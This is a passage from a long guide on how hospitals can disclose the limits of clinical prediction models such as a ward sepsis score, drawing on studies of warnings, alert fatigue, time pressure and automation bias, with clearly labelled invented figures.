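People may also look for information on a label that doesn't protect their patients. *Integrating Predictive Models Into Care* (2022) reports 46 interviews with clinicians, administrators, developers and other staff at an American academic medical centre about a prototype label for a hypothetical model that would help decide which patients with hepatitis C received costly treatment. Interviewees searched the label for the developer's name and for well-known institutions that used the model, because they had no time to evaluate its methods. The first Epic sepsis model would have passed this test because many hospitals used it, yet it missed two thirds of sepsis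 cases at the University of Michigan. Clinicians also asked for evidence from patients like their own, which is a better safeguard.

The users interviewed did not consider bias a priority. The researchers also interviewed ten specialists in prediction models, clinical care and health equity, who added the model's purpose and its relationship to existing inequalities to the label. A hospital that wrote its label only from users' requests might have left both out.

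Patients seem to ask about unrecorded variables more directly than clinicians do. *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models* (Sivaprasad and Reiter, 2024) examined feedback from 44 users, 37 of them patients, of an online calculator that estimates the chance of having a baby through IVF. Their most common question was whether the prediction still applied to them, given some fact the calculator did not include. It has no input for body mass index or smoking, for example, and both affect fertility. A nurse reading a patient's drug chart likewise needs to know whether a prediction still applies, given information the model did not use.

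### What to show beside the score

Participants in Mingels's study wanted a summary at first glance and more detail on demand. A workable rule for a hospital is to put only what could change the clinician's decision beside the score, keep the list of settings that call for caution one click away, and leave everything else in the label.

| Layer | What belongs there | Ward sepsis score |
|---|---|---|
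| Beside the score | A gap, failure or missing input that applies to this patient and could change what staff do next | Beta blocker with a normal pulse; no lactate result |
| One click away | Every caution setting, with the evidence for it | Dialysis: not tested, 20 sepsis cases (invented figure) |
| In the label | Everything else | Training data, test results, exact inputs, how the software fills gaps |

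A caution setting moves to the top layer when it applies to the current patient and could affect the decision. The direction of the error makes the second condition easy to judge. A warning that the score is too low matters only below the 15% alert threshold, because staff already have an alert above it, while a warning that the score is too high matters only above the threshold.

The size of the error also helps determine where to put the warning. The invented patient on a beta blocker has a score of 9% and a true risk of 18%, which fall on either side of 15%, so the warning belongs beside the score. If another patient had a score of 2%, even double that risk would be far below 15%, and the warning could stay one click away.

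The ward sepsis score receives no data on medicines, but the record software can check the drug chart and display the line. If the software can do this, the hospital should also ask the developer to add data on medicines to the model. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) note that such repairs can need a lot of new data and may cause other failures. They see a description of the fault as a stopgap while developers work on a repair.

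If the software has no access to the drug chart, it would have to show a line beginning "If the patient takes a beta blocker" for every patient with the same inputs and score. If 100 out of 1,000 such patients took a beta blocker (invented figures), the line would be irrelevant to the other 900, wasting their staff's time and adding to alert fatigue.

A warning can also appear too often in one place. On a kidney ward, a warning about dialysis would be on almost every screen, and staff would soon stop noticing it. The clinical lead there should decide whether to use the score at all.

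Information that could change the present decision should be visible without a click. In *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026) gave 15 lay people a screen showing a risk of type 2 diabetes, with a button for the model's limitations. Participants were asked to press every button, so the study can't show how many would have opened the limitations unprompted. Even with that prompting, unclear terms and thin explanations of the model's inputs hindered them.

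### The four parts of a warning

Each warning should give the condition under which the model may err, the direction of the error, its size if known, and what the clinician should do. Cabrera and colleagues similarly concluded from earlier research that a description of an AI's behaviour should be actionable, simple and significant. By "actionable" they mean that it helps people decide whether and how to override the output.

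A nurse should be able to check the condition in seconds. The condition can also concern how the model is used. Mingels cites a Dutch tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have completed curative treatment. A study used it to choose primary treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations. The label "Only for patients who have finished curative treatment" is short enough to fit beside the result.

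The table rewrites three vague warnings for the ward sepsis score.

| Patient | Vague warning | Rewritten warning (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a beta blocker, normal pulse, score 9% | Medication may affect the accuracy of this score. | Takes a beta blocker: score probably too low. About 18 in 100 patients like this develop sepsis, not 9. Respond as you would to an alert. |
| On dialysis, no alert | Use with caution in renal impairment. | On dialysis: too few sepsis cases (20) to know how well the score works. Do not take the lack of an alert as reassurance. Assess the patient as if there were no score. |
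| No lactate result, score 9% | Some input data may be unavailable. | Lactate not measured. Score would be 6% if normal, 17% or more if raised. Add lactate to the next blood test. |

The vague warning about medication gives a nurse as much reason to dismiss an alert as to worry about the lack of one. The rewritten version gives the direction of the error, so it provides no reason to ignore an alert, and it tells the nurse to respond because 18% is above the ward's threshold. Someone might still read it as a criticism of the drug and stop the beta blocker, just as a reader of the kidney disease chart might have stopped the insulin. The fuller entry one click away should explain that the beta blocker hides a sign of sepsis and that the warning is no reason to stop the drug.

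For dialysis patients, the disclosure can honestly give the direction only as "unknown" until the hospital has more cases. If the hospital later finds that the score caught 100 of 200 sepsis cases in these patients, the line can change to "misses about 50 in 100 sepsis cases, compared with 34 in 100 on the whole ward". The nurse would do much the same with either version, but would have a better reason with the second.

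The lactate warning ends with a test to order, and the clinical lead would have to decide how long the test can wait. The reminder that a normal result does not rule out sepsis can be one click away, or appear when the result comes back.

The action is the hardest part of a disclosure to write, and the developer usually can't write it alone. The AI experts in Mingels's study wanted developers and clinicians to draft warnings together, and suggested watching for misuse when people try out a prototype. On the ward, the developer or the audit team could supply the condition and the size of the error, and the clinical lead could decide what staff should do.

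### Numbers and the drug facts box

Trials with medicines offer some of the best evidence for putting figures in a short standard format. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch designed the drug facts box, a table of a medicine's benefits and side effects, and published two randomised trials of it in 2009. Wiencke describes the trials in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*, an article in their medical school's magazine. The participants were members of the public, not clinicians. According to HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers*, one trial had 231 adults and the other had 219, all aged 35 to 70.

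Everyone saw advertisements for two drugs with invented names and real data. One group also received the boxes, and the control group received the standard summary of risks and side effects. In the first trial, 70% of the people with boxes recognised that one heartburn drug was much more effective than the other, compared with 8% of the control group. In the second, 72% of the people with boxes identified how much a statin reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of the control group. In that control group, 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more.

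The differences are very large, but the standard material gave no data on how well the drugs worked. The trials therefore show that people can use such figures when given them, but do not show whether a table works better than a sentence with the same figures. Sivaprasad and Reiter found no conclusive evidence favouring numbers, graphs, text or tables for communicating risk to patients.

A drug facts box compares people who took the drug with people who did not. A similar box for a warning can compare patients with and without the condition, and it would fit in the layer one click away.

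| Score of 9%, fast breathing, raised white cells, normal pulse (invented figures) | Takes a beta blocker | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Develop sepsis within 12 hours | 18 in 100 | 8 in 100 |
| Do not develop sepsis | 82 in 100 | 92 in 100 |

Using "in 100" throughout lets the reader compare the columns without arithmetic. Comparing "one in six" with "one in twelve" would take longer, and saying that the drug "doubles the error" would leave out how common sepsis is.

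FDA medical officers who volunteered to write drug facts boxes in a pilot liked the idea but found it hard to produce an accurate one for drugs with several uses or many trials. A box for a sepsis score has the same problem if the score's performance varies between wards, so each box should cover one setting. It should also leave out percentages based on very few cases, such as the one for dialysis.

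### Experiments on describing an AI's failures

Cabrera and colleagues tested the effect of describing where an AI fails, in a study of 225 online workers with limited knowledge of the tasks. Each worker classified 30 hotel reviews as real or fake, 30 satellite images by type of land, or 30 birds by species. The simulated AI gave the right answer for 19 of the 20 ordinary items, but for only two of five items of one type and one of five of another. One group of workers saw no AI answers, a second saw the AI's answers for all items, and a third also saw a description of the AI's weakness on the ten items it handled badly. Workers in the third group were typically told that the model was 20% accurate for that type of item.

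Workers who had both the AI and the descriptions were more accurate than workers without help on reviews (95% interval: 6 to 22 percentage points) and on birds (0 to 16 points). Accuracy on satellite images did not differ significantly, probably because people were already about 90% accurate without help. These comparisons combine the effects of the AI and the descriptions. The descriptions did not significantly improve overall accuracy compared with the AI alone in any of the three tasks.

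The descriptions helped most with two similar woodpeckers, which the AI usually confused. People who saw only the AI's answer did worse on these birds than people working alone, but people who also saw the descriptions did not. A hospital similarly wants a warning to keep the score from misleading staff who could have judged correctly by themselves.

With the hotel reviews, however, workers who were told that the AI was right only 20% of the time on a group of reviews did no better on that group. Each review was either real or fake, so they could have been right 80% of the time on that group by always choosing the opposite of the AI's answer. Cabrera and colleagues think the descriptions were not actionable enough and left workers unsure whether to override the AI. This result is a good reason to end a warning with an instruction, although the study did not compare descriptions with and without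 one.

### Experiments on describing what an AI lacks

The closest test of a warning about unrecorded variables is a study of house price estimates. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) recruited 664 American adults online and did not require clinical experience. Participants saw eight facts about each house and a prediction from a model that used only five of them, leaving out the number of bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the materials. They estimated the prices of 12 houses, learning the true price after each one, then estimated 12 more without feedback.

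One group received no notice about the missing facts. Another received a single notice at the start. The third received that notice and, with every house, a reminder that highlighted the three facts.

| Group | How much closer to the true price than the model, on average |
|---|---|
| No notice | $17,466 |
| One notice at the start | $15,560 |
| Notice and reminders | $20,226 |

People improved on the model in every group, and neither kind of notice made a significant difference to overall accuracy. But among the 492 participants with less experience of browsing homes, the single notice significantly increased error, while the notice with reminders did not. Among the 172 more experienced participants, the reminders led people to rely more on combining the model's prediction with the missing facts, whereas the others often set the model aside. One who had seen only the single notice found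 the model's predictions unhelpful, partly because "they were missing information".

The experiment suggests that mentioning the missing medicines in a training session when a hospital introduces the score could make things worse, unless a reminder beside the score also names the missing fact.

It is hard to say whether reminders would help more on a ward than they did in the house-price experiment. Participants had only eight facts to read and got quick feedback, and even those who saw no notice learned to use the facts about bathrooms and materials. Holstein and colleagues think prompts might help more where people have more information and less feedback, which describes most hospital wards. But the experiment showed the missing facts on the same screen as the prediction, while a nurse may have to open another page or ask the family to find them.

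The heating predicted prices well by itself, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, because the other facts already carried most of the same information. Less experienced people who saw a notice tried to use the heating at first, then apparently learned from the feedback that it didn't help. Ward staff seldom find out so quickly whether an adjustment helps, and might go on adjusting for a fact that the score already reflects indirectly.

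### Combining a score with what the clinician knows

Even people who know what a model lacks may use that knowledge badly. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, argue that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's:

final estimate = w × algorithm's prediction + (1 − w) × own prediction

The weight w stays the same whether or not the person knows something useful that the algorithm doesn't. Suppose a nurse always gives the ward sepsis score a weight of one half (an invented figure).

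| Patient with a score of 9% | Nurse's own estimate | Average | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a beta blocker | 20% | 14.5% | 18% |
| Does not take one | 14% | 11.5% | 8% |

For the first patient, the nurse knows about the drug but follows the score too closely, so the nurse's estimate ends up just below the threshold. For the second, the nurse has no extra information, and averaging moves the estimate away from the truth. A better method is to start from the score and adjust it only for information the model lacked.

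Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people in an online experiment to predict demand for 20 products, and found that averaging their own predictions with the algorithm's increased their error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing people which facts the algorithm used reduced the error by 25%, even though they couldn't see how it worked. In a third, an intervention reduced the error by 34% by steering people away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. Forecasting sales is very different from nursing, so the size of these gains may not carry over, but the results suggest that a plain list of inputs can be useful without a chart of how much each one contributed.

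*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. In simple models where people make random errors, asking them how much to adjust the algorithm's prediction for information it didn't use leads to more accurate predictions than asking for their own forecast. A ward could apply this by asking the nurse "What do you know that the score doesn't, and how much should that change the 9%?" rather than "What do you think the risk is?"

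In a working paper by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), radiologists with AI assistance gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and did not allow for the overlap between the two. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls overlooking such an overlap "correlation neglect". A nurse who raises the 9% because the patient is breathing fast has counted the breathing twice, since the score already includes it. The entry one click away should therefore list what the score includes as well as what it lacks.

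Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either to the AI or to a human, and rarely to a human with AI assistance. The product forecasts suggest that people can learn to combine the two sources better, so improving the warnings may still be worthwhile. A sepsis score also can't take over a case, because someone has to examine and treat the patient. The hospital can still apply part of the advice by withholding the score where it is unreliable and leaving those cases to staff alone.

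### Whether warnings make users discard good advice

Developers and hospital managers may worry that if they admit a score's limits, staff will stop acting on it. A rough calculation with invented figures shows why this matters. The ward sepsis score catches 33 of every 50 sepsis cases and misses 17, of whom perhaps four take beta blockers. A warning about beta blockers might lead staff to catch all four. But if it also made them distrust the score enough to ignore four of the 33 correct alerts, or about one in eight, they would catch no more cases than before.

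The clinicians in Toronto told Tonekaboni and colleagues that acknowledging a model's imperfections makes it more trustworthy. Interviews are weak evidence of how clinicians will respond on a night shift, but the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues is broadly consistent with what they said. Workers who saw descriptions of the AI's failures gave it about the same ratings for helpfulness and trust as workers who did not, and were as willing to use it again. With about 25 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate fall in trust.

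The single notice about house prices is the best evidence for the worry that a warning will make people distrust the whole score. Holstein and colleagues think it may have reduced less experienced people's trust in the model instead of showing them how to use it. Reminders that named the missing facts may have limited their doubts to those facts. A specific warning therefore seems less likely than a general one to have this effect, though no one has shown this with nurses and a sepsis alert.

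In a fact-checking task, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people under-used an AI's predictions more because they were overconfident in their own information than because they doubted the AI. A disclaimer such as "clinical judgement always takes precedence" could encourage that overconfidence, since it gives priority to the staff's own view whether or not they have information that is missing from the score.

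Specific warnings could also make people rely too much on predictions that have no warning. Cabrera and colleagues think their descriptions made people rely more on the AI for items without a description, although the tests they report do not confirm this. Extra reliance would have been justified because the AI was right on 95% of those items. The ward sepsis score has no such record of accuracy. If a warning appears beside some scores, nurses may take its absence beside the others as a sign that someone has checked everything, and a message such as "no warnings apply" would make this worse.

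Some important facts can never trigger a warning because no software can detect them. The clearest example on the ward is a sudden change that the family has noticed. For a patient with a score of 9%, it raises the risk to 40% (an invented figure). The hospital can include only one permanent line, for the most important of these facts: "If the family reports a sudden change, respond as you would to an alert, even if the score is low."

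## Getting the disclosure used under time pressure

A warning about beta blockers takes a few seconds to read, but acting on it can take much longer if someone has to open the drug chart or examine the patient. A busy nurse may not have that time, so the hospital has to decide when each warning appears and whether the screen should make the user stop. Most of the relevant experiments tested how people respond to AI advice rather than to warnings about its limits, so they are only an indirect guide.

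### What haste does to checking

People make worse decisions in a hurry even without a computer's advice. In *The PERFORM Study*, doctors in training correctly answered 73.2% of questions about obstetric and gynaecological cases without a time limit and 49.6% with one.

Haste can also make people check advice less. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked online volunteers to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to each alien's symptoms. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some volunteers saw the recommendation with the puzzle, and others saw it only after giving a first answer. Those under time pressure had a clock for the whole session and a 60-second countdown for each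 puzzle, though they could overrun the countdown. The table gives the results for the 316 people in the second experiment.

| Without timers → with timers | Followed inferior or wrong advice | Seconds per puzzle | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 41% → 59% | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 36% → 44% | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% |

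When timed, people who immediately saw the AI's advice followed more of its poor recommendations. They still scored far better than timed people who had no advice, so relying on the AI was partly a sensible way to save time.

In an earlier experiment, 159 volunteers alternated between timed and untimed blocks. They did not follow poor advice significantly more often with timers (56%) than without them (51%). One reason may be that people who had worked with a timer kept up their pace after it was removed. If clinicians do the same, they may not go back to reading warnings carefully on a quiet shift.

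Pathology staff also relied more on AI when rushed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images had a ten-second countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

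The researchers also counted how often a wrong AI estimate led someone to abandon a correct judgement about whether a sample had enough tumour cells for a genetic test. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and equally often with and without the countdown. But the final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. Each average comes from only 19 assessments, and a countdown does not closely reproduce the pressure of a heavy caseload. Across all images, the AI did reduce the average error.

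These results suggest that people in a hurry rely more on whatever the screen shows. If a warning leaves them to work out what to do, they will probably rely on a plain number beside it instead. They might also be more likely to follow a short instruction, although none of these experiments tested that.

### Where intensive care doctors looked

Even when they have time, doctors may not look for the reason behind bad advice. Researchers at Imperial College London asked 38 doctors to each treat six patients with sepsis in a simulated intensive care room. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI's recommended doses with four kinds of explanation and could revise their own. The researchers had made up the recommendations. Each doctor received four that were safe and two that were unsafe, with doses far too high or too low.

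In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot, for the 19 doctors whose tracking glasses worked. The AI screen received an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The explanations received an average of 94 when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe. This difference was not significant, but the study had too few participants to rule out a real one.

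Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, report that the doctors did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice. The doctors still said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, compared with 29% of the safe ones, if a machine were about to carry them out. The scripted nurse then argued for one unsafe recommendation per doctor and persuaded two junior doctors to let it go ahead.

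The doctors evidently recognised most of the dangerous doses from their own knowledge. Clinicians can catch gross errors this way, but a sepsis score of 9% looks plausible even when the patient's true risk is 18%. The warning therefore has to appear whether or not the clinician suspects a problem.

The experiment had no time limit, and doctors spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each patient, so it does not show how they divide their attention in an emergency. They rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but those who rated an explanation highly did not look at it more, so their opinions are a poor guide to what they look at. Explanations may be more helpful when users can check them against evidence on the same screen, as *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* concludes for chest X-rays.

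### Overrides and alert fatigue

Hospital staff already dismiss most of the warnings they receive. In two Saudi hospitals, they overrode 95% of medication alerts, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. The software produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines doctors ordered for inpatients.

A high override rate does not prove that staff are careless or tired. They may override an alert because it is a duplicate or because the patient is a known exception (*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*). In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers judged only 7.3% of 382 medication alerts clinically relevant, but the researchers had deliberately chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often override. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*,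 users overrode a blood pressure alert for patients with kidney disease 59.6% of the time. Their most common reason was that they planned to repeat the measurement, which is often the right response.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that dismissing alerts can become a habit, causing staff to miss the ones that matter. Some staff even disable alarms. Of the 48 studies that examined alerts in the review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 reported negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed.

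Repetition seems to be a large part of the problem. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed more than 1.2 million reminders sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Their likelihood of accepting one fell a further 10% with each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and new reminders did not lose their effect over the following months.

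The study suggests that the ward would gain more from removing repeated warnings than from rewording them to look new. However, it compared clinicians with one another, so other differences between them may explain part of the pattern, and hospital wards may differ from primary care.

Staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. But nurses in San Diego answered nearly all of their COMPOSER sepsis alerts, which also appear when a chart is opened, so staff may still respond to a poorly timed alert if it is rare.

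### Choosing how often a warning appears

Suppose the ward shows a caution whenever a patient takes a medicine that can hide a sign of infection, such as a beta blocker, a steroid or paracetamol. The hospital could instead limit the caution to patients whose score might cross the 15% alert threshold after correction for the medicine's effect. In the table, a caution "matters" if it would change what staff should do. All the figures in this example are invented.

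| Per 100 scores (invented figures) | Any such medicine | Only if the score could cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Caution appears | 60 | 8 |
| Caution matters | 3 | 2 |
| Share that matter | 5% | 25% |
| Cases left without a caution | 0 | 1 |
| Reading time, at 5 seconds each | 5 minutes | 40 seconds |

The limited caution misses one of the three patients per 100 scores who need it, perhaps because that patient's score was so low that the rule classed any likely error as harmless. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how often nurses act on each version. If they act on the limited caution 60% of the time when it matters, it helps 1.2 patients per 100 scores (2 × 0.6). The broader caution, which reaches all three, would help as many if nurses acted on it 40% of the time (3 × 0.4).

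The broader caution helps more patients only if nurses respond to it at least two thirds as often as to the limited one. That seems unlikely when 57 of the broader caution's 60 appearances are irrelevant, but no study has measured the ratio for sepsis warnings, so the hospital would have to measure it on its own wards.

The safety committee should also look at the patient the rule misses. If relaxing the rule slightly would include that patient and bring the total to 12 cautions, three of them would matter, which is still 25%, and every patient who needed a caution would get one.

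A patient who stays on the ward for a week may have the same caution beside dozens of scores, and counting each score separately hides the effect of this repetition. The caution can stay visible beside the score, but it should not interrupt the nurse again unless the patient's medicines or risk have changed.

### Teaching the limits before first use

Staff could learn the score's limits before they start using it, which would take no time at the bedside. For *Hello AI* (2019), Carrie Cai and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know from the outset the AI's general strengths and weaknesses, and what its developers had designed it to do best. They compared this with getting to know a colleague whose second opinion they might seek.

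The interviews show that pathologists want this introduction, but not whether it improves their decisions. In the house price experiment, a single notice at the start led less experienced participants to make more errors. Festor and colleagues think a short briefing might have stopped the two junior doctors from giving in to the nurse, but they did not test this.

Training is probably still worthwhile, because a nurse who has never heard that the score lacks data on medicines may not understand a five-word warning. Practice cases where the score is wrong seem more useful than a list of limitations. Some should run at the pace of a real shift, since the alien experiment suggests that people carry habits from hurried work into calmer periods.

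A fixed line beside every score would reach staff who missed the training. Reminders shown with every house avoided the harm caused by the single notice, but the participants in that study had no deadline. On a ward, a line that never changes is as repetitive as a warning can be, which is a good reason to allow only one such line.

### Making people decide first or confirm

Designers can also use cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think about it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three versions with 199 online volunteers, who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. People had to press a button to see its suggestion in the first version, answer before seeing it in the second, and wait 30 seconds for it in the third.

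When the AI was wrong, people using these three cognitive forcing designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. They found the right ingredient in 27% of these cases, compared with 8% for the other group. People with no AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions, so cognitive forcing removed only part of the harm. Accuracy across all questions was about the same with and without cognitive forcing.

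Deciding first also helped in the alien experiment. Under time pressure, it reduced the share of poor advice that people followed from 59% to 44%, but added 14 seconds per puzzle. In an exploratory analysis, people who tended to follow the AI too readily benefited most. On hard puzzles, they scored 70% when they answered first and 55% when they saw the advice immediately. Other people were just as accurate either way.

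This method suits a doctor who opens the score deliberately on a ward round, because the software can prompt for a judgement before showing the number, but it does not suit an automatic sepsis alert, because the alert itself reveals the result to the nurse. Swaroop and colleagues also note that experts may pay less attention to advice once they have put effort into their own answer.

Neither experiment tested a required confirmation, which is a different kind of interruption. In *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings*, doctors had to review and confirm an AI's estimate of a patient's risk. They still decided about 10 seconds, or 12%, faster than doctors without the AI, so the confirmation step did not cancel out the time the AI saved. The comparison cannot show whether confirming made anyone more careful.

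Clinicians can come to click "I understand" as automatically as they dismiss alerts. Giving a reason demands more of them, and the review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* says single-site studies have shown that hospitals can require one for overriding serious alerts. It might be more useful to ask about the fact the model lacks. For example, "Has the family noticed a sudden change? Yes, no or not asked" prompts the nurse to find out. Such questions take time, so the ward should save them for decisions that are dangerous to get wrong, such as stopping observations because the score is low.

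### What happens when the software withholds a score

Withholding an unreliable score takes no reading time and prevents anyone from following it. The assumption is that clinicians will then decide as they would without the software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, using patients with breathing failure like those in the earlier heatmap experiment.

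Each clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. The AI gave separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For one group, the software replaced the harmful predictions with the message "the model defers to you" and left the others visible. About 11% of the withheld predictions were correct, because real software would sometimes withhold such predictions by mistake. The table covers only the conditions for which the software would withhold its prediction.

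| | No AI | Harmful predictions shown | Harmful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the rise in unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. Everyone in the group had to tick a box confirming that a withheld prediction did not mean the patient was free of the condition, but some may still have taken the message as a "no". Others may have concentrated on the diagnoses for which the AI still gave a prediction.

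The second explanation would not apply to the ward sepsis score, which predicts only one outcome. Jabbour and colleagues cite a wildlife conservation experiment in which people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, and withholding did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. Experience with decision-support software may also help. When the AI withheld its prediction, the share of missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used such software before, compared with 13 points among the rest. But the experienced group also included more physicians and older people, so experience may not be the cause.

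A message such as "No score: blood count missing. Check for sepsis now" tells the nurse what to do. The experiment tested only the message that left the decision to the clinician, so it is unknown whether this wording would prevent the missed treatments.

### Letting the software check

When the record software checks the patient's medicine list for beta blockers, the nurse skips the slowest step and only has to read an instruction. The study of drug allergy alerts applies the same principle, using evidence that a patient has tolerated a drug to identify false alarms.

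A warning based on the patient's medicine list can fail to appear if the list is incomplete. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that told doctors to verify a patient's home medicines, but appeared when they opened the task before pharmacists had finished their part. A sepsis score that reads the list at that moment might find no beta blocker because nobody has entered it yet. The nurse would then see no warning and could assume that medicines were not a problem.

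The software therefore needs to distinguish three situations. If the medication list includes a beta blocker, it should show the warning. If a pharmacist has confirmed that the patient takes none, it should show nothing. If nobody has checked the list, it should show a note that the list is unchecked, but only when a beta blocker could change the decision. Otherwise the software would show a caution for almost every new patient during the first few hours.

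### Seconds, minutes or longer

A warning that works on a ward round may fail in resuscitation, where staff are treating someone in immediate danger. The table shows which options suit the time available.

| Time for the decision | Suitable disclosure | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds, as in resuscitation | An automatic check and one short instruction | Clicks, waiting periods and anything on a second screen |
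| Minutes, as on a ward round | A warning that appears when its condition holds, with details one click away; a judgement before the score in difficult cases | Repeats for the same patient |
| Longer, as in a clinic | Figures for similar patients, a list of what the score lacks, and questions to the patient | Assuming that every appointment has time for them |

In resuscitation, the first line of a disclosure has to be enough on its own. *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) describes an explanation designed for a model that predicts clotting problems in injured patients. It has three levels of detail, and the first lists only the most important evidence for and against the prediction. The software chooses that evidence without asking the user for settings, because such requests are a problem under time pressure. A disclosure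 could likewise give the instruction at the first level and the reasons below it.

Some information is useful only when clinicians have time to think about it. Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed intensive care and emergency clinicians, who saw some value in examples of similar past patients for working out a diagnosis but did not find them appealing when time was short. Two patients with the same outcome may have reached it in very different ways, so clinicians have to take the time to compare their histories.

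On a ward round, one person can check a fact while the others continue. The doctor might ask the bedside nurse about any change the score could have missed, then open the score. This takes less than a minute and lets the team hear what the nurse knows before the score can influence the discussion.

Clinic visits can also be rushed. In *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence–Supported Shared Decision-Making in UK Primary Care*, patients doubted that general practitioners could review an AI tool during a consultation, which one 83-year-old woman said lasts five or ten minutes at most. Some suggested longer appointments or giving patients the tool in advance. Giving it in advance could also help with disclosure, since patients can check at home whether their list of medicines is right and report anything the model lacks.

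### When to restrict the tool

A disclosure cannot work if clinicians have no time to do the check it calls for and the software cannot do it for them. In an invented example, reading a warning takes 5 seconds and finding the medicine on the drug chart takes 40, but the team has 15 seconds to decide. Better wording might save two or three seconds, but finding the medicine would still take too long. The FDA uses a similar argument when it excludes time-critical software from its exemption for tools whose reasoning clinicians can review.

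Taking the score away has a downside, too. In the alien experiment, people under time pressure scored 51% without advice and 74% with an imperfect AI. The right comparison is therefore between staff using the score, with whatever warnings they can realistically heed, and the same staff without it.

Suppose that in one group of patients, every 100 uses of the score improve four decisions and make six worse (invented figures). If staff heed a warning one time in three, it prevents two of the six bad decisions, and the score does as much good as harm. If they heed it one time in ten, more than five bad decisions remain for every four good ones, and the hospital should switch the score off for that group. This assumes that the warning never leads staff to ignore the score when it is right. If it does, the case for switching the score off is stronger.

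The hospital can restrict a score without abandoning it. It might switch the score off in resuscitation but keep it on the wards, or send it to an outreach nurse who has time to check the chart before calling the bedside team. It can also forbid a particular use, such as treating a low score as a reason to delay antibiotics. Staff need to know when they are working without the score.

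## Testing the disclosure with clinicians and keeping it true

A warning about a model's score can be accurate, short and well timed without improving clinicians' decisions. To find out whether it helps, the hospital has to compare clinicians who see the warning with clinicians who don't. The test must include patients for whom the score is right, because a warning can also lead staff to reject good advice. The hospital then has to keep checking that the warning is still true, since the score may be updated or the ward may change.

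### Cases where the score is wrong and where it is right

The hospital could start by testing the warning on written accounts of past patients. Some of these patients take a beta blocker and have a score that is too low, so staff should respond even without an alert. For the rest, the score is right. The hospital would randomly assign nurses and doctors to see either the score alone or the score with the warning, and give them no more time than they would have on a shift.

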